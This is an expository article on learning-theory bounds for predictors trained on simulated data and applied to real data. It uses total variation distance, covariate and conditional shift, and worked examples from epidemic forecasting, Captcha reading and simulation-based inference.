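# Training on simulated data, testing on real data: error bounds from the divergence between the two distributions

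## The setting: a predictor trained in simulation and used on real data

Training on simulated data means fitting a predictor to examples that a computer program generates and then using it on real data. Researchers do this when real examples are scarce or costly to label, or when nobody can observe the quantity they want to predict, such as the true number of infections in an outbreak. Robotics, medical imaging, text recognition and epidemiology all use versions of the method. Simulated data never match real data exactly, so a predictor that does well on simulated data may do badly on real data. A family of inequalities in learning theory bounds the predictor's error on real data using its error on simulated data and a measure of how far the two kinds of data differ.

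Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained Mantis, a neural network that forecasts epidemics, on more than 400 million days of simulated outbreaks and no real ones. It takes up to 112 weeks of a real time series, such as weekly deaths in one US state, and returns forecasts with uncertainty ranges. On COVID-19 deaths early in the pandemic, its mean absolute error was 0.65 times that of a naive rule that repeats the latest value. The ratio was 0.66 for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ensemble, which pools dozens of expert-tuned models. The ensemble did slightly better on a second measure that also accounts for the uncertainty ranges.

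Those are good results, but the test was retrospective, and the simulator dates from after the pandemic and covers COVID-like outbreaks by design. Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, report that public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis. An agency that faces a new pathogen has no record of past forecasts for it. The agency can measure the network's error on any number of simulated outbreaks, and wants to know what that implies about the error on the real one.

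### The three parts of a simulator

*Learning From Simulators* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) describes a scientific simulator as a prior, a mechanism and an observation model, run in that order.

The prior is a probability distribution over the simulator's parameters θ. For respiratory diseases in the Mantis simulator, the recovery rate is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.33 per day, which gives an average infectious period of three to ten days. Population size ranges from 50,000 to 40 million. The prior also covers the structure of the model, with a simulated coin toss deciding whether a disease has carriers without symptoms.

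The mechanism takes θ and generates the course of an outbreak. The Mantis simulator sorts people into compartments (susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered) and moves them between these day by day. The chance that a susceptible person catches the disease on a given day rises with the share of the population that is infectious, and random draws determine how many people catch it. The output is a complete record of true infections, which no health department has.

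The observation model turns that record into the kind of data a health department might see. In most Mantis runs, only 5 to 40 percent of cases are reported at first, and the share rises to between 25 and 85 percent as testing expands. Early in an outbreak, reports can arrive one to three weeks late. Reported counts also drop on weekends.

Each simulation run produces an input x, which is the distorted series up to some date, and a target y. For a forecaster, y is what happens next, but for other tasks it may be one of the parameters in θ. The simulated pairs (x, y) follow a joint distribution Q, which gives a probability to every combination of input and target. Real pairs follow a joint distribution P.

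Q can differ from what a table of priors implies. The *Reservoir* paper, by Dudley and colleagues, documents the public version of the simulator, which discards outbreaks with too few infections (by default, fewer than ten, or five for endemic diseases) and draws again. Barely transmissible diseases are therefore rarer in the training data than in the prior.

A learned image generator also produces training data, but it has no scientific parameters or explicitly written mechanism. Its developers fit a neural network to real images so that it can turn random noise into new ones. The generator makes errors where real images were scarce or the fitting failed, whereas a mechanistic simulator makes them where the science is wrong or incomplete. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) describes one such fault in two older designs, variational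 autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. Both map a short vector of noise into the much larger space of images, so the images they can produce probably form a thinner set than the real ones, and Q may then give probability zero to much of what P produces. The paper calls the situation less clear for newer diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step and may give some probability to every part of the image space.

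Some predictors are trained on a mix of simulated and real data. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, a forecaster that treats a flu season as an image with weeks along one axis and locations along the other. Influpaint performed best when its diffusion model was trained on 30 percent surveillance data and 70 percent simulated epidemics.

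### Risk, and what more simulation can reduce

A loss ℓ(f(x), y) scores the prediction f(x) against the target y. Here it lies between 0 and some maximum L. (Squared error on death counts has no maximum, so the theorems apply to it only after someone caps it.) The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]  and  R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)].

The Bayes-optimal predictor f*_Q has the lowest risk under Q that any function of x could have, and f*_P has the lowest under P. For squared error it is easy to find. Fix an input x and let m(x) be the average of y given x under Q. The expected loss of predicting a number a is then

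E_Q[(a − y)² | x] = (a − m(x))² + Var_Q(y | x).

Only the first term depends on a, and it vanishes at a = m(x). So f*_Q(x) = m(x), and the risk of f*_Q is the average of the leftover variance, which is rarely zero because epidemics with the same early weeks can develop differently. The excess risk of a predictor f is its risk minus this minimum. Under squared error, it equals the average of (f(x) − m(x))².

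In a simulator, m(x) can be read as a Bayesian average over all the parameter settings that could have produced x, each weighted by its prior probability and by how well it accounts for x.

Training cannot search all functions. It picks from a hypothesis class F, for example every setting of the weights of one neural network, and it picks the member f̂ with the lowest average loss on N simulated pairs. The textbook name is empirical risk minimisation. The excess risk of f̂ under Q then splits in two, where inf stands for the lowest value that members of F can approach:

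R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f*_Q) = [inf_F R_Q − R_Q(f*_Q)] + [R_Q(f̂) − inf_F R_Q].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from searching only F, and the second is the estimation error, which comes from training on only N examples.

More simulation shrinks the estimation error for a simple reason. Suppose that for every f in F the average loss on the sample is within ε of the true risk R_Q(f), and let g be the best predictor in F. Then R_Q(f̂) is at most ε above the sample loss of f̂, which is no higher than the sample loss of g, which is at most ε above R_Q(g). The estimation error is therefore at most 2ε, and ε falls as N grows. Dudley and Eisenberg adapt a standard version. For a convex loss that changes at most K times as fast as the prediction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

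estimation error ≤ 4K·Rad_N(F) + 6L·√(log(2/δ) / 2N).

The Rademacher complexity, Rad_N(F), measures how closely members of F can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training inputs, and is higher for more flexible classes. With L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.008 at a million simulated examples and 0.0008 at a hundred million. For a large neural network, the Rademacher term is usually larger than the last term, but it also falls as N grows if F stays fixed.

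The approximation error depends only on F and Q, not on N. A straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong however many points are sampled from the curve. Odunlami and colleagues include this error in their bound for classifiers trained and tested on the same distribution. They show that the excess error is at most a constant times √(ε_F + r_N), where ε_F is the approximation error, which they call the approximation floor, and r_N shrinks like 1/√N.

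Dudley and Eisenberg argue that the floor is not much of a worry, since large neural networks can approximate almost any function. That is true of networks that can grow without limit, but it gives less assurance about any particular network. When Dudley and colleagues trained a different kind of network, with about 200 times fewer parameters, on the same 400 million simulated days, its error on real COVID-19 deaths was 89 percent higher than Mantis's. The two networks differ in both size and architecture, and the error is measured under P, so the comparison doesn't isolate approximation error. It does show that abundant simulated data did not make up for the lack of a suitable class. A third, smaller gap arises because training software finds only an approximate minimiser.

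### Two ways to shift, two ways to be misspecified

Everything so far concerns Q. A joint distribution is the product of the distribution of inputs and the distribution of the target given the input, and a simulator can get either one wrong.

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs differs between the simulated and real data. An image generator might draw dogs mostly outdoors in daylight, while the photographs users later submit show them mostly indoors. A picture of a dog gets the label "dog" in both cases. Odunlami and colleagues assume this kind of shift throughout.

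Conditional shift is a difference in the targets that go with the same input. Reservoir, for example, leaves out the way fear of infection changes people's behaviour. After eight weeks of steeply rising deaths, the rise in the simulator tends to continue until immunity, the season or a programmed intervention ends it. In reality the rise may slow sooner, because people may already be staying at home. The simulator's random changes in the transmission rate imitate this only in part, since they don't respond to deaths. A predictor can therefore match f*_Q perfectly on such an input and still predict real deaths wrongly.

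The two shifts usually occur together. A wrong prior alone typically causes both, because it changes how often each input appears and the weights in the average m(x).

The word "misspecification" also has different meanings in two literatures. Dudley and Eisenberg mean simulator misspecification, where Q differs from P because of a wrong prior, a missing mechanism or a poor observation model. Statisticians more often mean class misspecification, where the hypothesis class does not contain the Bayes-optimal predictor. Either can occur without the other. A network can be too small to learn the optimal predictor even from a perfect simulator, and a network flexible enough for any task can be trained on a simulator that models the wrong disease. Class misspecification also depends on the distribution. F may contain f*_Q but not f*_P, in which case tests on simulated data will not show that the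 class is too narrow for the real task.

### Synthetic training as inference in the generator's model

An early and clear account of what such training does came from a study of Captchas, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, wrote generators for seven Captcha styles and trained a network for each to recover the text y from the image x. The network outputs probabilities q(y | x), and its loss is −log q(y | x). Adding and subtracting log Q(y | x) inside the expectation gives

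E_Q[−log q(y | x)] = E_Q[KL(Q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x))] + constant.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The constant is the uncertainty about y that remains after seeing x, and it does not depend on the network. Minimising the loss therefore pushes q(y | x) towards Q(y | x), which would be the Bayesian posterior for the text if Captchas came from the generator. The network performs approximate Bayesian inference in the generator's model, and it is fast because the slow computation happens once, in training. Later work used the same idea deliberately. *OutbreakFlow* describes a network trained on a simulated epidemic model and then used to infer the model's parameters from observed COVID-19 data in Germany.

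Every term in the equation is an expectation under Q, so the equation doesn't guarantee accuracy on data from a different distribution. Le and colleagues found that their networks read 93.6 percent of synthetic Wikipedia-style Captchas and 91.0 percent of synthetic Facebook-style ones, but practically none of the 500 hand-labelled real Captchas from each site. Changes too small for a person to notice also lowered the Wikipedia network's success rate on synthetic images. Faint pixel noise cut it from 93.6 to 24.0 percent, and a one-pixel change in letter spacing cut it to 65.2 percent. A generator with more varied distortions raised the rates on real Captchas to 81 percent for Wikipedia and 42 percent for Facebook.

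Mantis was trained only on simulated diseases with average infectious periods of ten days or less, while hepatitis B can persist for years. On hepatitis B it still came second of four models in mean absolute error, with 0.85 against the best model's 0.82. Dudley and colleagues caution that the hepatitis series is flat and noisy, with little in it to predict. Even so, a large error in the simulator did little visible harm there, whereas an imperceptible one ruined the Captcha readers' performance. The mere fact that Q differs from P is therefore little guide to how well a predictor will do on real data.

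For any predictor f,

R_P(f) = R_Q(f) + [R_P(f) − R_Q(f)].

Simulation can measure the first term to any desired precision. The bracket depends on P, for which labelled examples may be few or absent, and it can be as large as L if P is unrestricted. A predictor's output on inputs that Q never produces has no effect on R_Q. Odunlami and colleagues stress that even infinite synthetic data therefore cannot distinguish a predictor that is right on those inputs from one that is wrong on all of them. Inferring low error under P from low error under Q requires some assumption about how the two distributions are related. The crudest candidate is a limit on their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.

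## The basic bound, with total variation distance

A limit on the total variation distance between P and Q also limits how much a predictor's error rate can differ between simulated and real data, because making a mistake is an event. If P and Q never differ by more than 0.05 in the probability they give to any event, a classifier that mislabels 10 percent of simulated cases mislabels at most 15 percent of real ones. Similarly, for any loss between 0 and L, the expected loss on real data is at most 0.05L higher than on simulated data.

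To prove it, write p and q for the probabilities (or densities) that P and Q give to a pair (x, y), and let A be the set of pairs for which p is larger than q. As Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, point out, no other event separates the two distributions more than A does, so

TV(P,Q) = P(A) − Q(A) = ½ ∫ |p − q|.

The ½ is there because p and q both sum to one. Whatever P has in excess on A, it lacks outside A, and the integral counts both. Now split the gap between the two risks of a predictor f in the same way:

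R_P(f) − R_Q(f) = ∫_A ℓ·(p − q) + ∫_{outside A} ℓ·(p − q).

On A the loss is at most L and p − q adds up to TV, so the first integral is at most L·TV. Outside A, p − q is never positive and the loss is never negative, so the second integral is at most zero. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction, and therefore

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ L·TV(P,Q).

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a version of this bound for binary classifiers. It compares only the input distributions and adds a separate term for the average difference between the two labelling rules. Its divergence equals 2·TV, so the divergence term is twice as large as the argument above requires.

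### From risk to excess risk

Dudley and Eisenberg apply the inequality to networks trained on simulations, but they bound the excess risk, which compares the network f̂ with the best possible predictor for real data. Their proof takes three steps:

1. R_P(f̂) ≤ R_Q(f̂) + L·TV, which is the inequality applied to the network.
2. R_P(f*_P) ≥ R_Q(f*_P) − L·TV, which is the inequality applied to the best real-world predictor.
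3. R_Q(f*_P) ≥ R_Q(f*_Q), because f*_Q has the lowest risk under Q by definition.

Steps 2 and 3 together give R_P(f*_P) ≥ R_Q(f*_Q) − L·TV. Subtracting this from step 1 leaves

R_P(f̂) − R_P(f*_P) ≤ R_Q(f̂) − R_Q(f*_Q) + 2L·TV(P,Q).

The factor of 2 appears because excess risk is the difference between two risks, and both change when the data change. In the worst case, moving from simulated to real data raises the network's risk by L·TV and lowers its competitor's by the same amount. A bound on the network's risk alone includes L·TV only once.

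The three steps hold regardless of how f̂ was trained. Dudley and Eisenberg assume that their networks can approximate any function and that training converges to f*_Q, but they need these assumptions only to make the first difference on the right small. The proof also works if both optimal predictors are restricted to the hypothesis class. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) measures excess risk this way for classifiers trained on a mixture of real and generated data, and its bound also uses the TV between the two. Because the generator learns from the same real examples as the classifier, the bound must also include a measure of how much the generated data would change if one real example were replaced.

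With the finite-sample bound from the previous section in place of the excess risk under Q, the whole bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_P(f̂) − R_P(f*_P) ≤ [inf_F R_Q − R_Q(f*_Q)] + 4K·Rad_N(F) + 6L·√(log(2/δ) / 2N) + 2L·TV(P,Q).

The 4 and the 6 come from a standard inequality, with 2 and 3 in their places, that limits how far any predictor's true loss can exceed its average loss on the sample. Dudley and Eisenberg apply it twice, once to f̂ and once to the best member of F. Their proof mistakenly subtracts one upper bound from another, when the best member of F needs a bound in the opposite direction. The result still holds because Hoeffding's inequality provides that bound, by limiting how far a single fixed predictor's average loss on the sample can differ from its true loss, and the constants 4 and 6 are large enough to cover it.

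In practice nobody would compute the Rademacher term for a large network. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest estimating the synthetic excess risk from held-out simulations, but these can be used to estimate only R_Q(f̂), and the excess risk also depends on R_Q(f*_Q), which is usually unknown. In one of their experiments, on recovering a simulator's parameters from its trajectories, they approximated f*_Q with a weighted average over simulated reference cases. The trained network recovered the parameters more accurately than this approximation, so the approximation cannot have been optimal. A cautious user can replace the excess risk with R_Q(f̂). The resulting bound is always valid, but it is loose when the target is hard to predict even with a perfect model.

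### A case where the bound is nearly exact

Suppose a task has one possible input, a target y that is either 0 or 1, and a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction. Under Q, y = 1 has probability 0.501, so f*_Q predicts 1. Under P, it has probability 0.4, so f*_P predicts 0. With enough simulated data, training finds f*_Q, which has zero excess risk under Q. On real data, f*_Q is wrong 60 percent of the time and f*_P is wrong 40 percent of the time, so the excess risk of f*_Q is 0.2. TV is 0.501 − 0.4 = 0.101, and the bound gives 0.202.

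Steps 1 and 2 of the proof hold with equality here. The trained predictor's risk rises from 0.499 to 0.6 and its competitor's falls from 0.501 to 0.4, each by exactly 0.101. The bound's slack of 0.002 comes from step 3, which replaces the competitor's simulated risk of 0.501 with the lowest one, 0.499. Moving the 0.501 closer to 0.5 makes this slack arbitrarily small, so no constant below 2 would be valid in general. The example also works at larger distances. If y = 1 never occurs in reality, TV is 0.501 and the trained predictor is always wrong, even though a perfect predictor exists. A better bound therefore has to use something about the problem besides TV.

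The excess risk can also be zero at the same TV. Let y = 1 have probability 0.9 under Q and 0.799 under P. The TV is again 0.101 and the bound is again 0.202, but the best prediction is 1 under both distributions, so there is no excess risk. TV measures how much probability has moved, but the excess risk depends on whether the move changes which prediction is best, and by how much.

### When the penalty is too large to use

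Excess risk cannot be larger than L, so the bound is vacuous once TV reaches ½, when the penalty alone equals L.

The bound on excess risk can be tightened for tasks with little unavoidable error. Excess risk is never larger than risk, so R_Q(f̂) + L·TV also bounds it, and this bound is the smaller of the two when R_Q(f*_Q) is below L·TV. For example, a classifier with an error rate of 2 percent in simulation and a TV of 0.6 has an excess risk of at most 0.62 on real data. This bound is not vacuous, but with two labels it is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

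The same inequality implies that TV is at least as large as the measured gap between the two risks. The Captcha network that failed on real Wikipedia-style images misread images with probability 0.064 under Q and close to 1 under P, so TV was at least about 0.93. The bound on real-data error was correct and nearly exact in this case, but nobody could have used it beforehand to predict whether the network would read real images well or fail.

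Simulating more examples does not reduce the penalty. With L = 1 and a TV of 0.101, as in the example, the penalty is 0.202 for any N. That is about 25 times the last sampling term in the previous section, which was for a million simulated examples. Beyond a million examples, a more realistic simulator can improve the bound far more than additional runs of the old one, as Dudley and Eisenberg also conclude.

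The error on real data may depend on the network's architecture, even though the penalty in the bound does not. Two networks with the same risk under Q may rely on different features, and if the simulator gets only one of those features wrong, only the network that relies on it will do worse on real data. The bound is the same for both networks, so it can't help in choosing between them.

### Many small errors add up to a large distance

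For most real inputs the more serious difficulty is that TV approaches 1 as the number of measurements grows, even when each of them is nearly right. Gaussian data show this clearly, because Devroye and colleagues quote an exact formula for two Gaussians that have the same covariance and different means:

TV = Pr(−Δ/2 ≤ Z ≤ Δ/2).

Z is a standard normal variable, and Δ is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a sensor gives n independent readings and the simulator's mean for each reading is off by 0.1 standard deviations. Squared distances add across independent readings, so Δ = 0.1·√n.

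| Independent readings | Δ | TV | Penalty, 2L·TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 L |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.25 L |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.77 L |
| 182 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 L |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.89 | 1.77 L |

TV rises because it takes into account every event, including those that depend on all the readings together. A single reading gives almost no evidence of whether it came from the simulator. The average of 1,000 readings has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so an error of 0.1 in the mean is easy to detect. If the simulated mean is 0 and the real one is 0.1, the average exceeds 0.05 with probability 0.94 in reality and 0.06 in simulation. Before rounding, these probabilities differ by the 0.89 in the table.

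A predictor may not use the information in that average. If it uses only the first reading, and the target depends on that reading in the same way under P and Q, the relevant distance is 0.04. Ben-David and colleagues object to TV for this reason. They call it overly strict because it takes the maximum over all measurable sets, when only the sets on which some member of the hypothesis class errs can matter. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) repeats the objection and calls the resulting bound very loose.

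Three years of daily case counts contain more than a thousand numbers. The table does not apply to them directly because they are correlated, but small, persistent errors accumulate in the same way. This weakens Dudley and Eisenberg's proposal that experts set a conservative upper limit on TV and use the penalty as a safety margin. The experts would base that limit partly on comparisons of simulated and real reporting delays, noise and similar features. As Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge elsewhere, such comparisons give a lower limit, because the distance between the complete data sets is at least as large as the distance between any single feature of them. In the table, someone who checked one reading at a time would find a distance of 0.04 every time, while the true distance was 0.89.

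TV can even equal 1 when the two distributions are very close together. Devroye and colleagues give the case of two Gaussians that lie on different flat subspaces, such as two parallel planes. One plane contains all the probability of the first distribution and none of the second, so TV stays at 1 as the planes move closer together, until they coincide. The older image generators from the previous section can have the same problem. If real photographs almost never fall exactly on the thin set of images such a generator can produce, TV is close to 1 however realistic its images look.

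### The linear-dynamical-system experiment

Dudley and Eisenberg tested their bound on a system in which they could set the simulator's error themselves. The state at time t is a list of d numbers, x_t, and a matrix A turns it into the next state, with some noise:

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + ε_t.

The noise ε_t is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate. They fixed a matrix A₀, generated training data from it, and trained a neural network to predict the next state from the current one under squared error. For the "real" data they used A* = A₀ + δU, where U is a random matrix scaled so that its squared entries sum to one. Here δ is the size of the error, not the probability in the finite-sample bound. They measured the network's test loss as δ went from 0 to 2. Changing the matrix changes the next state that follows a given state, which creates conditional shift. Each state in a trajectory is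 also the next input, so the distribution of inputs shifts too.

They compared the test loss with two versions of the bound, each using a different stand-in for TV. The worst-case version uses δ·√d/σ. The data-dependent version uses

(1/2σ)·E_Q‖(A* − A₀)·x_t‖,

which is half the average distance between the two predicted next states, in units of the noise. This expression has a sound origin. For a given x_t, the next state is Gaussian under both matrices, with the same covariance and different means. Pinsker's inequality, which says that TV is at most √(KL/2), then limits the distance to exactly Δ/2.

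The test loss rose smoothly with δ and stayed below both curves. The data-dependent curve followed the loss more closely than the worst-case curve, which Dudley and Eisenberg call "conservative". They conclude that the experiment validates the theorem.

It is weaker evidence than that. The theorem requires a loss with a maximum L, but squared error with Gaussian noise is unbounded. The penalty is proportional to L, yet the paper gives no value of L for the plotted curves. The plots also show test loss, while the theorem bounds excess risk. Even a perfect predictor has a test loss of dσ² here, because the noise is unpredictable.

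The data-dependent stand-in for TV averages over states from the simulated system and leaves out the drift in the inputs, so it can fall below the true distance between the joint distributions. The worst-case stand-in assumes that no state is longer than √d. Gaussian noise can push a state past that length, and a large δ can make the system unstable, so that states keep growing. The worst-case stand-in also exceeds 1, the highest value TV can have, when δ is greater than σ/√d.

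A smoothly rising loss is weak evidence about the theorem, because the loss would rise this way whether or not the theorem were true. A network that has learned A₀ perfectly misses the real next state by δU·x_t plus the noise, so its excess risk is δ²·E_P‖U·x_t‖², which grows at least as fast as δ². Both stand-ins grow in proportion to δ, so for any fixed L the excess risk must overtake both curves at some δ, but the plots stop at δ = 2.

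In one dimension, we can check the bound by hand. Let x have the same standard normal distribution under P and Q, set σ = 1 and U = 1, and cap the squared error at L = 9, which corresponds to a miss of three noise standard deviations. Averaging the exact Gaussian formula over x gives TV = (2/π)·arctan(δ/2).

| δ | TV | Excess risk of f*_Q under P | Penalty, 2L·TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 2.8 |
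| 1 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.55 | 9.0 |

The bound holds, but it is about twelve times too high at δ = 0.5 and six times too high at δ = 1. At δ = 2 it equals L and is vacuous. Raising the cap L from 9 to 100 increases the excess risk at δ = 1 only from 0.89 to 1.00, but it increases the penalty from 5.3 to 59. Without a cap, as in the experiment, the penalty is infinite for every δ above zero.

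## When the simulator is wrong: inputs, labels and what each costs

Total variation distance does not separate wrong input frequencies from wrong labels, although the two errors have different consequences. If the simulator can produce every input that occurs in reality, a predictor that has learned everything it can from the simulator loses accuracy only because of wrong labels.

Write P_X and Q_X for the distributions of real and simulated inputs, and TV_x for the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of y at one input x. Adding and subtracting p(x)·q(y|x) gives

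p(x,y) − q(x,y) = p(x)·[p(y|x) − q(y|x)] + [p(x) − q(x)]·q(y|x).

Take absolute values, integrate over x and y, and halve:

TV(P,Q) ≤ E_P[TV_x] + TV(P_X, Q_X).

The first term is the conditional part, averaged over real inputs, and is zero under pure covariate shift. The second term is the input part.

### A perfect learner pays only for the conditional part

Suppose that training succeeds completely and returns f*_Q. At each input x, f*_Q makes the prediction a with the lowest value of E_Q[ℓ(a, y) | x]. That expectation involves the simulated targets at x, but not how often x occurs. Each input can therefore count as a small prediction problem of its own, with only one possible input. The three-step proof behind the basic bound applies to each of these problems and gives

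E_P[ℓ(f*_Q(x), y) | x] − E_P[ℓ(f*_P(x), y) | x] ≤ 2L·TV_x.

Averaging over real inputs gives

R_P(f*_Q) − R_P(f*_P) ≤ 2L·E_P[TV_x].

The right-hand side no longer contains the input part. Under pure covariate shift it is zero, so f*_Q is also the best predictor for real data, however large TV(P,Q) is. The earlier simulator, with a small error in each of 1,000 sensor readings, had a TV of 0.89 and a penalty of 1.77L. But a perfect learner trained on it has no excess risk if the target depends on the readings in the same way in simulation and in reality.

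This result fails for real inputs that the simulator never produces. Training does not determine f*_Q on those inputs, so its excess loss there could be as high as L. If they make up a share u of real inputs, the bound becomes 2L times the conditional part over the remaining inputs, plus L·u.

The new bound is also not always the smaller one. Rearranging the same algebra shows that E_P[TV_x] is at most TV(P,Q) + TV(P_X,Q_X), so it can be up to twice TV(P,Q). Both bounds hold for f*_Q, so a user can take whichever is smaller. The factor of 2 has to stay because the nearly exact example for the basic bound had a single input, so all of its shift was conditional.

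Actual networks do not reach f*_Q. Wrong input frequencies raise their error on real data when the remaining mistakes fall on inputs that are rare in simulation but common in reality.

### Where errors in the simulator end up

For a predictor that estimates the simulator's parameter θ, Bayes' rule shows where each of Dudley and Eisenberg's three sources of misspecification enters:

Q(θ | x) = π(θ)·Q(x | θ) / Q_X(x).

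The prior is π(θ), and the mechanism and observation model together determine Q(x | θ). An error in any of the three usually changes both Q_X and the conditional distribution Q(θ | x), but the relative size of the two changes varies.

If the simulator's prior for θ is wrong, the resulting error in the conditional distribution of θ given the data shrinks as the data become more informative. Suppose readings of θ have normal noise with variance 1, both in simulation and in reality. The simulator draws θ from N(0,1), but real values follow N(2,1). With n readings of the same θ, the simulated posterior mean is too low by 2/(n + 1).

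| Readings of the same θ | Input part | Conditional part | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.0004 |

The joint distance TV(P,Q) is 0.68 in every row because the two joint distributions differ only in the prior. The basic bound is therefore vacuous for any number of readings. The perfect-learner bound falls to 0.16L at 100 readings, because that many readings almost determine θ and the prior hardly matters.

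More readings do not correct a wrong mechanism in the same way. If the simulator has the wrong relation between θ and x, that error affects how every additional reading is interpreted. The conditional part can even grow, because the two posteriors narrow around different values. A missing mechanism can also change a forecaster's target directly, as the behavioural response missing from Reservoir does.

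An inaccurate observation model does the same kind of damage when it distorts features that carry information about the target. If it distorts only irrelevant features, it causes pure covariate shift, which does not increase a perfect learner's error.

### A simulator that matches the readings and gives the wrong answer

Suppose an instrument's real readings follow N(θ, 1), but the simulator produces N(θ+2, 1) because someone misjudged the instrument's zero point. Suppose also that the prior on θ is nearly flat. Given a reading x, the simulated posterior for θ is close to N(x−2, 1), so a perfectly trained network estimates θ as x − 2, when the right estimate is x. The network's error is the reading's noise minus 2, so its mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 1 for the best predictor.

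The problem is hard to detect from the readings alone. If the prior is normal with a standard deviation of 100, the input part of the distance is only 0.008, while the conditional part is 0.68. Even with unlimited simulations, it would take about 10,000 real readings, each of a different θ, for the gap of 2 between the real and simulated averages to reach two standard errors. If the real values of θ are 2 higher on average than the prior assumes, no number of readings is enough, because the real and simulated readings have identical distributions.

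*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this example to show that no amount of data removes the bias. With 100 readings of the same θ, the network in the example would give an estimate that is wrong by 2, with a reported standard deviation of 0.1. Under the usual statistical definition, this simulator is not misspecified, because setting its parameter to θ − 2 reproduces the readings exactly.

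The offset does no harm if the target is another reading from the same instrument. The network's estimate of θ is 2 too low, but the simulator adds 2 to get from θ to a reading, so the prediction is x, which is correct. Whether an error causes conditional shift therefore depends on which quantity is being predicted. An epidemic simulator that assumes too high a reporting rate might forecast reported cases well and still underestimate infections. Agreement between simulated and observed data is evidence about forecasts of the same kind of data, but it cannot show that predictions of an unobserved quantity are accurate.

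A similar error occurred in astronomy. In *When precision exceeds fidelity*, Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the mass of the black hole in the galaxy NGC 4697 by fitting simulated discs of rotating gas to radio observations. All their models used a simplified brightness profile, in which the gas gets fainter exponentially with distance from the centre. In three of the models, they also inferred the mass of the stars from the motion of the gas. When they fitted these three to lower-resolution data, the distribution of stars changed to compensate for the wrong brightness profile. This improved the fit but, by the researchers' estimate, overstated the black hole's mass by 22 to 66 percent. The bias was undetectable in models that took the stars' distribution from images, and in higher-resolution data.

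The team used an explicit likelihood and no trained network, but a perfect network would reproduce the same posterior, including its bias. To correct the bias, they refitted the brightness profile in a more flexible form with everything else fixed, and calculated how much the change in the predicted data would shift the mass estimate. After the correction, each of the three models gave consistent masses across the datasets. The method requires someone to suspect the right component, and it assumes that the mass estimate responds roughly linearly to the error. It also doesn't correct for errors in other shared assumptions, such as gas moving in circles in a thin disc.

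### How much damage a small error can do

Simulation-based inference is the main field in which researchers train networks to estimate a simulator's parameters, θ. In its most common form, neural posterior estimation, the network takes an observation x and returns a probability distribution over θ. Researchers train it on pairs of parameters and simulated observations, using the same logarithmic loss as for the Captcha readers. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, warn that results can suffer severely when no parameter setting makes the simulations resemble the real data.

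O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, measured such damage on an epidemic model. The network had to infer the infection and recovery rates from six summaries of an outbreak, including its average size, the day of its peak and the correlation between infections on consecutive days. The "real" outbreaks came from the same model, except that 5% of each weekend day's infections went unrecorded until Monday. Because these outbreaks were also simulated, the researchers knew the true rates.

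They trained on 100,000 simulations and tested on 1,000 outbreaks. They measured error as the distance between the true rates and values drawn from the network's posterior, in units of the prior's standard deviation. A second score measures whether the posterior's uncertainty ranges contain the true rates as often as they should. It is zero when they do and negative when the ranges are overconfident.

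| Method | Error, correct simulator | Error, delays missing | Coverage score, correct simulator | Coverage score, delays missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.047 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.45 |
| Preset noise added in training | 0.072 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Learned error model | 0.055 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Leaving out a five percent reporting delay multiplied the plain network's error by 14 and made it severely overconfident, probably because simulated epidemics are smooth from day to day. A weekly fluctuation barely changes the size of an outbreak, but it can shift the day-to-day correlation to values that almost never occur in simulation. If so, much of the damage comes from inputs on which the network had little or no training, and a perfect learner might have avoided some of it. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

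### Repairs that use unlabelled real data

The learned error model in the last row of the table is the researchers' own correction method. It treats a real observation as a simulated one plus normally distributed noise, whose size and correlations may depend on θ. The method fits this noise to real observations without known parameters (10,000 in this test) so that the extended simulator gives them a high probability. It then trains the network further on simulations with the fitted noise added. In the epidemic task, the fitted noise was large in some directions and small in others, so the network learned to rely less on the summaries that the delays had distorted and to keep using the rest.

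This almost completely repaired the coverage but only partly improved the accuracy. The error fell from 0.67 to 0.44, still about nine times the plain network's error with a correct simulator. When the simulator was correct, the repair raised the error slightly, from 0.047 to 0.055, and made the uncertainty ranges a little too wide.

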